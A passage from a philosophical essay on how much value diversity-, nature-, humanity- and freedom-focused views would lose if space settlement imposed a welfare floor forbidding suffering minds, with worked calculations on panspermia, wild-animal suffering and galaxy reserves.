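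The measure does not distinguish a fascinating difference from a horrible one. In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman (1993) applied it to cranes but counted beauty and other direct benefits separately, noting that they could be added to diversity afterwards. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) describes a ranking of his that does this, with one term for a species' distinctiveness and another for its special usefulness or appeal. The same method could give despair a penalty. If despair had a distinctiveness of 21 and a penalty of 30, including it would make the collection worse, so the floor would sacrifice no value. Only people who set the penalty below 21 would object to the floor.

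Three items are also too few to represent the possible minds. Settlers could replace despair with painless kinds of mind that nobody has yet imagined. How well this works depends on how many independent ways minds can differ. Suppose that minds can vary along k dimensions, and that the permitted minds form a scaled-down copy of the whole space, filling a share p of its volume. Every distance is then multiplied by p^(1/k), including the distances between minds in the best collection of a given size.

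| Share of possible minds forbidden | Cost with 1 dimension | Cost with 10 | Cost with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 21% | 2.3% |

If minds can differ in memory, senses, speed, body and many other ways, a welfare floor that excludes half of all possible minds hardly reduces the differences among those that remain. The loss is severe only for someone who thinks the difference between joy and misery is far greater than all the others, as it was in the distances used in the example of despair.

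Copies add nothing to Weitzman's measure of diversity, because an identical item is at distance zero from one already present. A single despairing mind therefore supplies as much diversity as a galaxy of identical ones. If the collection includes everything that has ever existed, human history has already supplied grief, terror and toothache, so a welfare floor on new minds would reduce diversity only by preventing forms of suffering that nobody has felt yet. This last argument isn't available to people who want the universe to be diverse at each moment.

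### Who gains from variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in a comment on Forethought's newsletter, thought it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes a particular person worse off and nobody better off, so it is hard to see how the added variety could be justified to that person. Thornley cited Bostrom's remark that a utopia should be judged by how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

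MacAskill replied that the claim was always about the pattern of value in the world, and that if only benefits to individuals can count, then art, knowledge and nature can't have value of their own either. He also returned to choices within a life. Someone who chooses a range of wonderful experiences makes some future moments less good than they could have been, but he argued that this is not a valid ground for complaint if the life as a whole is richer.

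*The Reified Referent*, a forum essay, sharpens Thornley's objection. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never hear of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. Every experience is equally good, so neither person would care about switching worlds, yet the Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher. The essay concludes that this preference belongs to an imaginary spectator. It acknowledges that nobody feels a total utilitarian's sum either, but replies that the sum adds up only what individuals feel. Another commenter answered that adding is itself a choice about how to combine lives, and that no method is neutral. That seems right, so the sealed rooms example is an appeal to an intuition that only some people will share.

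The objection is harder to dismiss when the variety includes suffering. In MacAskill's comparison, the people who lose out still have very good lives, whereas a mind that exists to add despair to a collection suffers for the sake of a pattern it will probably never know about.

The essay also raises the practical fear that people who prize variety might come to favour ever deeper lows as well as higher highs, because a turbulent life includes a wider range of feelings than a calm one with the same total welfare. On MacAskill's version, they shouldn't favour deeper lows for their own sake, because the level of welfare isn't part of an experience's type and bad experiences subtract value. But doing so is a natural consequence of wanting variety of every kind, and a risk if whole lives are the items whose variety is valued. A zero floor would let the range widen only upwards.

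Complexity raises a similar question, but unlike diversity, it can exist in a single mind. The essay groups complexity with beauty and wilderness as things people value apart from anyone's experience, and argues that it is suspicious that all of them are so pleasant to think about. People who do value complexity would keep most of it under a welfare floor, because the floor applies only to minds and does not restrict storms, mathematics or unfeeling machinery.

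The loss within minds also looks small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind can be in any of 200 equally common moods and that half of them are bad. Specifying its mood takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Without the bad moods it takes 6.6 bits, a loss of one bit in a mind whose memories may take up trillions of bits. Designers could recover even that bit by dividing the pleasant range more finely, as Pearce's gradients of bliss would allow. Someone who values the complexity of tragedy in particular, rather than complexity in general, would lose more.

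Under a welfare floor, most people who value diversity may lose the most value to compliance checks. MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and very different human-like lives might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it had no inhuman, artificial or alien minds. Suffering would also be hardest to detect in those minds. Suppose inspectors can vouch only for minds somewhat like ours, these make up a tenth of the landscape by value, and nobody may create a mind without the inspectors' approval. The expansionist would then lose about 90% of a full landscape's value, even if none of the excluded minds would ever have suffered. If settlers could instead create any mind that inspectors had no specific reason to suspect, the expansionist would lose much less, but some of the strange new minds might suffer in ways that nobody had learned to recognize.

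## Views that value wild nature and natural evolution

People who value diversity can often replace a painful kind of mind with a painless one and lose little of what they value. This is harder for people who value wild nature, because hunger, disease and predation are part of the process they want to spread. How much they would lose under a welfare floor depends on what they value about nature, which may be living matter, the range of species, the sight of wild animals, or evolution without intervention among sentient creatures.

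### Seeding other worlds

The cheapest way to spread nature is directed panspermia, sending hardy microorganisms to lifeless planets in the hope that they will take hold and evolve. The chemist Michael Mautner makes a moral case for it in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009). Mautner values the pattern that all cells share, in which genes code for proteins and proteins help copy genes. Under "panbiotic ethics", the goal is to spread this pattern as widely as possible. Solar sails could carry capsules of microbes to nearby stars, or to clouds where new stars are forming. Mautner thinks that a few hundred seeded systems would make life secure while leaving hundreds of billions of stars untouched.

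Mautner measures the amount of life in kilogram-years, which is the total mass of living things integrated over time. The Solar System's carbon-rich asteroids could support about 6 × 10²⁰ kg of life. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years, that comes to 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years.

On this measure, a kilogram of moss is worth as much as a kilogram of gazelle. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that animals hold about 0.4% of the carbon in living things and plants more than 80%. Keeping every animal off the new worlds would therefore reduce total value by at most about 0.4%, and probably not at all, since plants and microbes could use the same carbon.

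But Mautner hopes for more than biomass, and a welfare floor could frustrate those other hopes. The capsules would also carry plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals, to start "higher evolution", and some of the descendants might build civilizations that spread life further. Mautner adds that humans may wish to maximize conscious life in particular.

Mautner argues in part that organisms behave as if their purpose were to survive and multiply, so humans, as living things, share that purpose. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, replies that this confuses what living things tend to do with what people should aim at. The reply is convincing, but the case for seeding doesn't depend on Mautner's claim. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, asks us to imagine the last human, who knows that all life on Earth will die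 painlessly after her and could save some of it with a fair amount of effort. Sivula thinks most people would say she acts wrongly if she doesn't try. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and possibly rare, and if humanity may not last long, there is a case for sending microbes soon.

Sivula distinguishes strong biocentrism, which values every living thing, from weaker versions that value only complex or sentient life. If plants feel nothing, a strong biocentrist can fill planets with forests without violating any welfare floor, but a biocentrist who values only sentient life wants the same organisms that a floor protects.

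### Killing as part of nature's worth

Some environmental philosophers value wild natural processes more than the amount of life. Holmes Rolston thinks people should rescue a child from a grizzly bear, but not a fawn. *Rolston, Chap. 4, CNV*, a set of teaching notes on his work, summarizes the underlying idea that nature is amoral but still good. Rolston also stresses that predators and prey have shaped each other, and that deer would not be as fast or alert without cougars.

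Ned Hettinger goes further in a passage that Tomasik quotes, saying that respect for nature includes respect for "painful killings for the purpose of life support". In *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, Hettinger (2010) counts the suffering and death of prey as important disvalues, but also finds a "tragic beauty" in predation that has positive value. Someone who agrees would think a painless wilderness lacked something valuable.

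Other environmentalists could accept an end to predation. In *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, the philosopher Ty Raterman argues that people can wish no animal had to eat another without being obliged to intervene. He thinks a world without predation would be better, so a welfare floor that ended predation would remove something he already regrets. His remaining losses would come from the management needed to maintain such a world.

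In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) wants a universe of "weird and beautiful Earths", each with its own flourishing ecosystem. Owe values ecosystems above all, but also values the wellbeing of the organisms in them, and lists minimizing suffering among the challenges. Owe would also rather build complete habitats than scatter microbes, and designed habitats leave more room for welfare rules. But Owe strongly suspects that sentience is widespread in nature and takes plant intelligence seriously. If plants can suffer, even a planet of forests might violate a welfare floor.

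### Why natural selection breaks a floor

In a stable population, each pair leaves an average of two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair lays a million eggs, the other 999,998 offspring die before breeding. Few animals lay that many, but Sivula reports that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000.

Many of these deaths don't violate a welfare floor, because the embryo dies before it can feel anything. But if, for illustration, 99% of the million die at that stage, about 10,000 young animals that can feel are left, and nearly all of them will starve, fall ill or be eaten.

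Having fewer young reduces the number of deaths, but some deaths are still needed to keep the population from growing without limit. If every pair raised four young that went on to breed, the population would double each generation and grow about 10³⁰-fold in a hundred generations. Without management, hunger, disease or predators usually prevent this. Some animals breed less when food is short, but a strain that held back less would tend to spread if it left more surviving young as a result.

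Selection requires only that some animals leave more descendants than others. A gene that gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring will spread from one in a thousand animals to half the population in about 700 generations, whether the carriers escape more predators or have larger families. Wardens could in principle keep evolution going with contraception and painless deaths, but they would have to do so forever, and the evolution would no longer be unmanaged.

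Milder floors help these views less than one might expect. On the invented scale used earlier for the climber, suppose a tadpole has 100 waking hours at +0.1 each, and then an insect larva eats it over ten minutes at −90 an hour. The good adds up to 10 points and the bad to 15, so the tadpole's life fails the whole-life floor. It also fails an extreme-suffering floor at −50. The climber's 400,000 good hours outweighed a single bad one, but most wild animals die before they can accumulate many good hours.

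### Does suffering predominate in nature?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that animals' total suffering probably exceeds their total enjoyment. In Ng's model, animals try harder to breed when success feels much better than failure. Feelings use energy, so selection favours animals that produce a given gap between the two feelings with the least energy. Ng based the conclusion on this model and on the fact that far more animals fail than succeed.

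In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng found an error in this model. Their paper, *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?*, reports that the corrected model no longer supports the conclusion and does not settle the question.

A simplified version shows how the answer can go either way. Let E be the enjoyment of each success, S the suffering of each failure, and n the number of failures per success. Suppose that a feeling of intensity x uses energy in proportion to x^p, with p greater than 1. Selection then minimizes E^p + nS^p while keeping the gap, E + S, fixed. The minimum is where E^(p−1) = nS^(p−1), which gives

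total suffering / total enjoyment = nS / E = n^((p−2)/(p−1))

With a million eggs per pair, n is about 500,000. These are the results for three invented values of p:

| p | Total suffering compared with total enjoyment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | one 500,000th as much |
| 2 | equal |
| 3 | about 700 times as much |

Nobody has measured p, so the theory alone cannot settle the matter. Groff and Ng's illustrations suggest that the balance may lean further towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences. They also found that a higher failure rate can raise or lower average welfare, depending on the species.

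It is also uncertain which animals feel anything. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of researchers launched in 2024, finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only a realistic possibility of it in other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. A floor would still allow coral reefs, rivers full of trout and meadows full of bees if only mammals and birds feel, but little beyond plants, fungi, microbes and the simplest animals if fish and insects feel too.

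Ng's question matters a great deal to a total utilitarian deciding whether wild nature is worth creating at all. It has much less bearing on whether a floor binds, because a floor applies to each mind separately. One starving fawn would violate the zero floor even if enjoyment in nature outweighed suffering a hundredfold.

### The dispute over panspermia

Early writing on the ethics of seeding focused mostly on protecting alien life. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) suggests that a mission could satisfy most ethical systems by avoiding any planet with signs of life. Sivula considers this problem manageable, since missions could choose very young planets or ones where chemistry prevents life from starting.

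O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, shifts attention to the animals that might evolve from microbes sent to seed other worlds. O'Brien argues that the structure of natural selection explains why suffering is so common on Earth and makes it predictable elsewhere. O'Brien also argues that people who create sentient beings owe them something, as parents do, and that someone who launches microbes at a distant star can never meet those duties. This second argument doesn't depend on adding up pleasure and pain.

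*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* considers the reply that anyone who opposes new wildlife must also favour killing existing wildlife. It answers that we can condemn conceiving a child with the intention of abandoning it without wanting to kill orphans. Another reply is that ecosystems have a value of their own that outweighs the suffering. The paper argues that it is presumptuous to bring an animal into a painful life for the sake of something that makes no difference to how that life feels. This moral objection is serious, but it doesn't change the value cost, which depends only on nature-valuers' own standards.

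Sivula concludes that seeding other worlds with life could be supremely good or bad, and that humanity should hold off until research has settled more of the facts. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, both call for a temporary moratorium, although one of them leans towards valuing life itself and the other towards valuing only how living beings feel, as Sandberg explains in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, expresses doubt that worries about suffering would stop anyone serious about seeding, and notes that we choose life although it always brings some suffering. However, the people who make that choice have already survived childhood, and a hatchling that starves in its first week cannot make it.

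According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg calculate that each year of waiting puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of reach. But at the rate Ord estimated, even a thousand-year moratorium would lose only about 0.000015% of what is reachable. The risk of extinction could make the loss from waiting much larger. Sivula cites Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of not surviving the next century. If nobody would then be left to launch the probes, someone who could seed the galaxy now would lose about 17% of the expected value by waiting a hundred years.

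A floor that still allowed some seeding would avoid much of that loss. Microbes would meet the floor on arrival, but their descendants might not. Animals took about three billion years to appear on Earth, so seeders could choose planets that will stop being habitable sooner than that. They could also send machines to monitor each planet and intervene if anything began to feel. But the machines would have to work for billions of years, possibly after the civilization that sent them had died out. They would also add to the expense of a mission whose payload could otherwise be a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores, on Soryl and Sandberg's figures.

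### Substitutes for wild ecosystems

Tomasik imagines a bargain between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, and lists several concessions that might satisfy people who value nature while causing less suffering. These concessions preserve very different parts of what people love about nature.

The mildest option is to leave out the animals that people care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. People who love elephants and eagles would hardly notice, but those who love working ecosystems would lose pollinators, decomposers and much of the food web, unless machines or microbes did the same jobs. If insects feel, leaving them out could prevent an enormous amount of suffering. It would not satisfy a welfare floor, though, because the elephants and eagles would still get hurt.

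Keeping some members of every species would please people who value variety but don't need billions of each. It satisfies a welfare floor only if keepers look after the animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one planet in a million is enough to hold every species, and that a fully protected planet needs a thousand times the resources of a wild one. The protected reserves would then use about 0.1% of the resources that could have supported wild planets. The loss in quality might be larger, because lions that never hunt would gradually lose their skill at it, and keepers would have to breed them deliberately to preserve the traits that make them lions.

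Engineers could also alter living animals so that the young feel nothing until they are past the most dangerous stage. Real predators would still eat real prey, and the food web would stay intact. But if feeling pain helps the young survive, mutants that feel it early would spread, and keepers would have to remove them. Selection for early pain might be weak in larvae, because many of them die by chance, whatever they can feel. Adults would still feel pain, so they would need separate protection.

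Robot animals would preserve the spectacle of wild nature. Tomasik imagines lifelike machines whose capacity to suffer switches off at the right moments, such as when another robot eats them. He admits that robots might need to suffer a little to function well, though they could manage with simpler minds because they would have no real predators to escape. Mautner would give them no value because they contain no genes or proteins. In *Consciousness Explained*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods, even if he never saw them. He added that he would be less satisfied with "robot beasties", which suggests that he would still value them somewhat. People like Dennett value wild animals partly because they are real, and better robots couldn't replace that part of the value.

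Simulated wildlife could be far more plentiful than biological wildlife, because a planet like Earth intercepts less than a billionth of its star's light and computers in orbit could use much more. Tomasik suggests skipping the calculations in the virtual animals' brains that would produce suffering. This should be easiest for the last moments of a fatal attack, when pain can no longer improve the animal's later behaviour. Hunger, fear and injuries that the animal survives do affect what it does next, so removing them would change the simulation. People who value virtual nature might therefore give up very little under an extreme-suffering floor, and rather more under a zero floor. Tomasik warns that future people might prefer realism and give the animals lifelike brains that suffer.

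| Substitute | What a nature-valuer keeps | What a nature-valuer loses | Can it satisfy a zero floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer insects | large wild animals, most scenery | numbers, part of the food web | no |
| Protected copies of every species | species, living bodies | wildness, hunting skills | yes, with constant care |
| Animals whose young feel nothing | real predation, most of the food web | evolution without management | only if adults also get protection |
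| Robot animals | spectacle | organic life, authenticity | yes, if the robots never suffer |
| Simulations without suffering | spectacle, vast numbers | physical reality, some realism | yes, if the skipping is complete |

If the floor applied only beyond Earth, people who value wild nature could also keep Earth's original biosphere. Jebari and Sandberg (2022) argue in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* that a technological civilization could extend the biosphere's life, perhaps by several billion years.

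### From almost nothing to almost everything

Under welfare floors, people who value living matter of any kind would lose almost nothing they value, provided plants and microbes don't feel. People who mainly want species to survive or want to see wild animals would also lose little, because they can accept reserves, robots or simulations. Dennett and others who insist on real wild animals would lose more. Someone who values only unmanaged selection among sentient animals would lose close to 100% of what they value under all four floors, and extra planets would not reduce that loss.

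Many people who value nature hold a mixture of these views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of what someone values is plant and microbial life, 30% is species and spectacle, and 20% is wild evolution among animals that feel. If a zero floor removes none of the first, a tenth of the second and all of the third, they lose 0 + 3 + 20 = 23% of the achievable value.

The last part may be smaller than it first appears. A seeded wilderness is already partly artificial, because someone chose the planet and the organisms. Sivula notes that the philosopher Robert Elliot denies that engineering can restore the value of nature. Anyone who extends this view to seeded planets has little reason to want them, with or without a floor. People who do want them must accept human intervention at the start, and some might accept it later too. Others would say that a process produces something wild only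 if people leave it alone after starting it. Under a floor, they would lose nearly everything they value in a seeded planet, even if no animal ever noticed the wardens.

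## Views that value the continuity of humanity

Humans evolved too, and their lives contain pain for much the same reasons that a fawn's life does. People who want humanity to last therefore face a problem like the nature lover's. Its size depends on whether they want to preserve the human species, recognizably human lives and cultures, or human nature as evolution left it.

### Species, ways of life and human nature

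Musk argues for settling other planets so that the species survives. Someone with only this aim need not care how the survivors live or feel, as long as they are human.

Others want people to go on living in ways we would recognize, with families, love affairs and funerals. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) offers a theoretical basis for this in *Humanity's End*, arguing that the value of an experience depends on the species of whoever has it, which gives us a strong reason to remain human. Agar opposes radical enhancement, meaning changes that take people well beyond the limits of human biology, but not every change. According to Bronstein's (2010) *Book review*, an earlier book by Agar defended parents who enhance their children, provided the changes enrich the children's life plans.

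The strictest view, whose best-known defender is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, is that human nature itself should stay unmodified. In *Sorry Our Souls Just Died*, an extract from a book on biotechnology, Fukuyama (2002) says human nature gives "stable continuity to our experience as a species". In *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk about the same book, Fukuyama (2002) adds the political argument that equal rights rest on the observation that people everywhere are much alike. If rich parents could buy genetic advantages, some children might be born "booted and spurred" and others with saddles on their backs, an image Fukuyama takes from Thomas Jefferson.

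Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, is more concerned with what makes a single life go well. Kass (2003) argues in *Beyond Therapy* that human fulfilment depends on our being needy, mortal creatures who long for things. People who share these three critics' values may want unmodified humans to be among the settlers of other galaxies, though none of the three was writing about space settlement.

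### One galaxy in twenty billion

Each of these aims needs only a small part of the universe. Tomasik expects the desire for the human race to survive to be "quite cheap" to satisfy on a cosmic scale. People who want only human survival gain far more from a guaranteed small share than from a gamble on controlling everything, so they have a strong reason to compromise.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI that converts the accessible universe into hedonium. We would probably all die, because human brains are an inefficient source of pleasure. Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years, and was inclined to prefer this even if turning everything into hedonium were the morally right choice. In a 2025 Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill turned the same idea into a trade that divides the galaxies. The common-sense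 utopia in a companion essay has a hundred billion people alive at any time, so each of them could have a star in the Milky Way.

Bostrom assumed that a hundred billion other galaxies would remain for hedonium. With the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable, the reserved fraction is

1 / (2 × 10¹⁰) = 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or 0.000000005%

The Milky Way is brighter than the average galaxy and produces about a billionth of the starlight from all reachable galaxies. Total utilitarians would lose as much by reserving it as by setting out four months later, if we count galaxies, or five years later, if we count starlight. Even if ships could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, leaving about 20 million galaxies within reach, the reserve would be a tiny fraction of the total.

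A border around the Milky Way would not last, because our galaxy will merge with Andromeda. The Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around us, would make a more durable reserve and would still be only about three parts in a billion by number of galaxies. After about 150 billion years, nothing from outside could reach it. This isolation would protect the people inside from hostile neighbours, but it would also keep out anyone who wanted to check whether they were suffering.

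The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to judging the sacrifice as a fraction. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he points out that Bostrom's choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

A total utilitarian should agree that the absolute loss is enormous, but in a trade the utilitarians would get human support in return. If that support raised their chance of getting the other galaxies by one in a million, the expected gain would be at least a thousand times as large as the loss of the Milky Way.

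### What each floor would forbid

A floor could still be a large sacrifice for people who value continuity, because it would apply inside the reserve. Every unmodified baby will sometimes be in pain, so a zero floor without exemptions would forbid ordinary human birth, as would a raised floor. People already alive could live out their lives, but unmodified humanity would end with them. Someone who values only unmodified human nature would lose close to 100% of what they value, however many galaxies the reserve contained.

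Someone who cares about the species would lose far less, if people who never feel worse than neutral still count as human. This is hard to deny, because a few people today feel almost no pain and nobody doubts they are human. Agar's argument is less clear here, because nobody has precisely defined what it takes to remain human, and the argument mainly gives existing people a reason not to change themselves. If the value of an experience depends on the species of the person having it, new kinds of people could have experiences that are just as valuable for them. But unmodified parents might find it painful to raise a child who could never share their sorrows.

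The whole-life floor would allow most births but forbid parents from knowingly creating a life with more bad than good in it, such as that of a child with an untreatable disease that causes severe pain until an early death. Fukuyama would probably accept much of this, since he supports treatments for terrible diseases and objects only to redesigning the species. But any child might have a miserable life, so a floor that allowed no risk would end ordinary births, as the zero floor would. A floor that allows ordinary births has to accept some risk, and therefore some lives that fall below it.

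An extreme-suffering floor would forbid little that these views value, especially if everyone could get relief from agony on demand. Kass is grateful that medicine relieves both mental and physical suffering, and concedes that shame, guilt and traumatic memories can be crippling when they are extreme. The floor would still allow ordinary disappointment and sadness. But relief on demand doesn't fully satisfy the floor, because a baby can't ask for it and a mourner may refuse it. Strict compliance would require relief that starts automatically, which would bother people who think they should be free to face their own pain.

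### The case for keeping grief

Under a zero floor, the loss to people who value human lives and cultures depends on how much of human life requires bad moments. Kass gives several reasons to think much of it does.

One argument is that feelings should fit the facts. Someone who witnesses a murder ought to remember it as horrible, and Kass writes that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being". This is persuasive about our world, but a civilization that had ended murder would give people less to be troubled about. They would still have some reasons for distress, since people would still die and leave each other.

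Kass also argues that pleasure is worth little when separated from the activity that normally produces it. Nobody who loves baseball wants the pleasure of playing without swinging the bat. This argument counts against hedonium and euphoric drugs, but it has little force against a welfare floor, which leaves people free to play baseball as long as they feel no pain.

A more serious objection to the zero floor is that anyone who cannot grieve has not loved, and that anyone who aspires to something must first feel its absence. The claim about aspiration seems too strong, because people can long for things even on a good day, and Pearce's gradients of bliss would allow that. The claim about grief seems harder to answer, because if a mother's worst hour after her child's death were still mildly pleasant, most people would doubt that she was grieving.

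Kass values decline as well as grief. He quotes Montaigne, who observed that illness loosened his own attachment to life and made death less frightening. People whose last illness never felt bad might cling to life until the end. A civilization could respond by making lives much longer, but Kass thinks this would distract people from living well.

He has a separate objection to drugs and implants that change how people feel. When a loved one arrives and our mood lifts, we understand why, but a drug lifts it without giving us a reason. This objection is stronger against treating adults than against altering embryos, because people who had a higher range of moods from birth would still cheer up or lose heart for reasons they understood. Fukuyama, by contrast, considers inherited changes potentially the most dangerous.

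*Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* quotes a passage where Fukuyama says human dignity depends on "the full human emotional gamut" at least as much as on reason or moral choice. A zero floor would remove the lower part of that gamut from everyone born under it. Fukuyama also thinks dignity comes from all the human qualities together, so he could not treat this as the loss of one replaceable part. His argument about equality is less of a problem for the floor, because it counts mainly against changes that only some people get. If everyone's range of feeling changed in the same way, people would still be alike.

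Fukuyama also cannot easily avoid the problem by calling pain removal therapy, which he accepts, rather than redesign, which he rejects. Kass, who shares many of his fears, finds the distinction between therapy and enhancement unhelpful because nobody can say exactly what counts as healthy or normal.

An article in The Spectator claims more bluntly that without suffering there would be no art. It also concedes that joy prompts art, which weakens the claim considerably. Settlers could take all the existing art with them, but it is much less certain that people who had never felt worse than neutral could understand *King Lear*.

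### Three ways to allow ordinary births

The simplest way to keep unmodified humanity is to exempt it from the floor. People could go on having children as they do now, while the floor protected every other kind of mind. Those who value continuity would give up almost nothing, but the suffering-focused side would have to tolerate the remaining pain, and the children would bear it without having agreed to it.

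An exemption would need a clear limit. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, repeats his estimate that the resources of space could support the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ human lives run as brain emulations on computers. If an exact emulation counted as an unmodified human, the exemption could cover most of the minds in the universe. Limiting it to biological births would prevent this. The exemption would also need lasting legal protection because, as Forethought points out, a majority can ban things that only a minority values. People who no longer suffered might well vote to stop others from having children who would suffer.

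Another option is voluntary modification, which would let each adult decide whether to give up feeling worse than neutral. Nobody would have to change, and less suffering would remain than under a full exemption. But children would suffer for years before they could choose, and if their parents chose for them, the change would no longer be voluntary. People who value unmodified human nature might also see it survive only in a small group. Humanity would be divided, as Fukuyama fears, and only one part would be able to suffer.

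The floor could instead cover only newly designed minds, such as digital workers and hedonium. The burden of complying would then fall on their designers, and human families would hardly notice the rule. People could also keep horses, dogs and farms as they do now, which many cultures would miss if the floor protected animals. However, this narrower floor would do nothing to limit the suffering of those animals.

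The following calculation uses invented numbers to compare how much suffering would remain. Suppose the reserve holds 100 billion people, and each unmodified person spends 100 hours a year feeling worse than neutral. There are 100 animals for every person, and each unprotected animal also has 100 such hours a year. Under voluntary modification, a fifth of the people are children who have not yet chosen and a fifth of the adults refuse, so 20 + 16 = 36 billion people remain unmodified. Only newly designed minds live outside the reserve, and they suffer only if there is no floor.

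| Rule | Who still suffers | Hours of suffering per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary modification, with animals protected | children, and adults who refuse | 3.6 trillion |
| Exemption for unmodified humans only | everyone in the reserve except animals | 10 trillion |
| Floor only on newly designed minds | people and animals in the reserve | 1,010 trillion |
| No floor, and 20 billion galaxies with as much suffering as the row above | minds in every galaxy | 20 trillion trillion |

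Even a floor that covered only newly designed minds would prevent all but one part in 20 billion of the suffering in the last row. Most of the remaining suffering would be in animals, so people who want to reduce it further could achieve more by asking for animal protections than by opposing human births.

Even with the exemption, the reserve would contain about 12 times as much human suffering as Earth would with eight billion people on the same assumptions. If the Milky Way had ten billion people around each of a hundred billion stars, it would hold 10²¹ people, and their suffering would be ten billion times the figure in the table. Limiting the number of unmodified people would therefore matter much more than limiting the number of galaxies they may settle. Those who mainly want humanity to last would lose little by accepting a population limit, since on their view the first hundred billion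 people matter far more than the next.

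## Views that value free creation and open-ended change

People who value free creation would rather leave the outcome to future beings, whereas people who want humanity to last know roughly what they want to keep.

People who hold these views could object to a welfare floor for three reasons. It forbids minds that somebody might want to create or become. Applying it to every mind requires inspectors with power over everyone. And settlers who restrain themselves may lose ground to settlers who don't. The obvious way to prevent that is to bind everyone to the floor, but this makes the problem of the inspectors' power worse.

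### Minds that somebody might want to create

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that we should let our artificial descendants differ from us and choose what they become. He counts AIs as descendants because they will inherit our culture, which he thinks has mattered more than DNA in human evolution for at least ten thousand years. He thinks people who insist on perfectly "aligned" AI are asking for minds that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He expects free AIs to spread through the space of possible minds as settlers spread through physical space.

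A floor would take away little of this. The traits Hanson expects us to pass on include awe, laughter, love, art, markets and liberty. Of these, only love seems to need bad moments, and only if Kass is right about grief. Whoever designs a mind has to give it some range of feeling, and including agony doesn't make the mind any freer. This is a reply to the objection that building a mind that cannot suffer is a kind of mind control.

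Effective accelerationists want technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of their thinking, civilization should capture and use more and more free energy, and it doesn't matter whether the minds that do so are biological. This goal doesn't require suffering, so what the floor forbids would matter to accelerationists only if painless workers need more resources than ones that suffer.

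Artists might have a stronger complaint. With enough computing power, a playwright could create a king who really goes mad on a heath, and a welfare floor would forbid this because a real mind would suffer. The floor would still allow ordinary fiction, since invented characters feel nothing. But an author who simulates a character in enough detail might create a mind by accident, and the floor would then apply to it.

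The freedom to reproduce conflicts with a welfare floor more directly. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) considers uploads, human minds running on computers. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double every few days or faster. If one upload and all its copies each made one copy a day, they would outnumber the stars within reach after 74 days. Bostrom concludes that a welfare programme that guaranteed uploads an income but let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

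A floor doesn't have to guarantee an income, because copies can be paused and a paused copy feels nothing. It would, however, stop people from running copies they can't keep above the stated level. Reproduction wouldn't be unlimited without a floor either, because poverty would eventually limit copying. With a floor, people would reach the limit sooner and at a higher standard of living.

A person who wants to explore despair in their own mind has a better case, since nobody else gets hurt. An exception for consent would allow this, but copying complicates consent. Suppose someone copies their own mind, lets the copy despair for an hour and then deletes it. The copy remembers agreeing to this, but it may no longer consent after the first minute.

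### Diversity and the fear of suffering

The dispute between the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković shows why people who value freedom distrust arguments from suffering. In an article for Nautilus, Torres predicts that settlers on different worlds will evolve and modify themselves into different species with different cultures. These species will struggle to trust one another, so each will arm itself against the rest, even if all of them want peace. Space is too large for a common government to keep order as states do on Earth. Deterrence would fail too, because a victim with billions of possible enemies couldn't tell who had attacked.

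Torres concluded in a 2018 paper that every second of delay in settling space is "immensely desirable". The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) but doubts it, because isolated colonies that share no resources have little to fight over. He also asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

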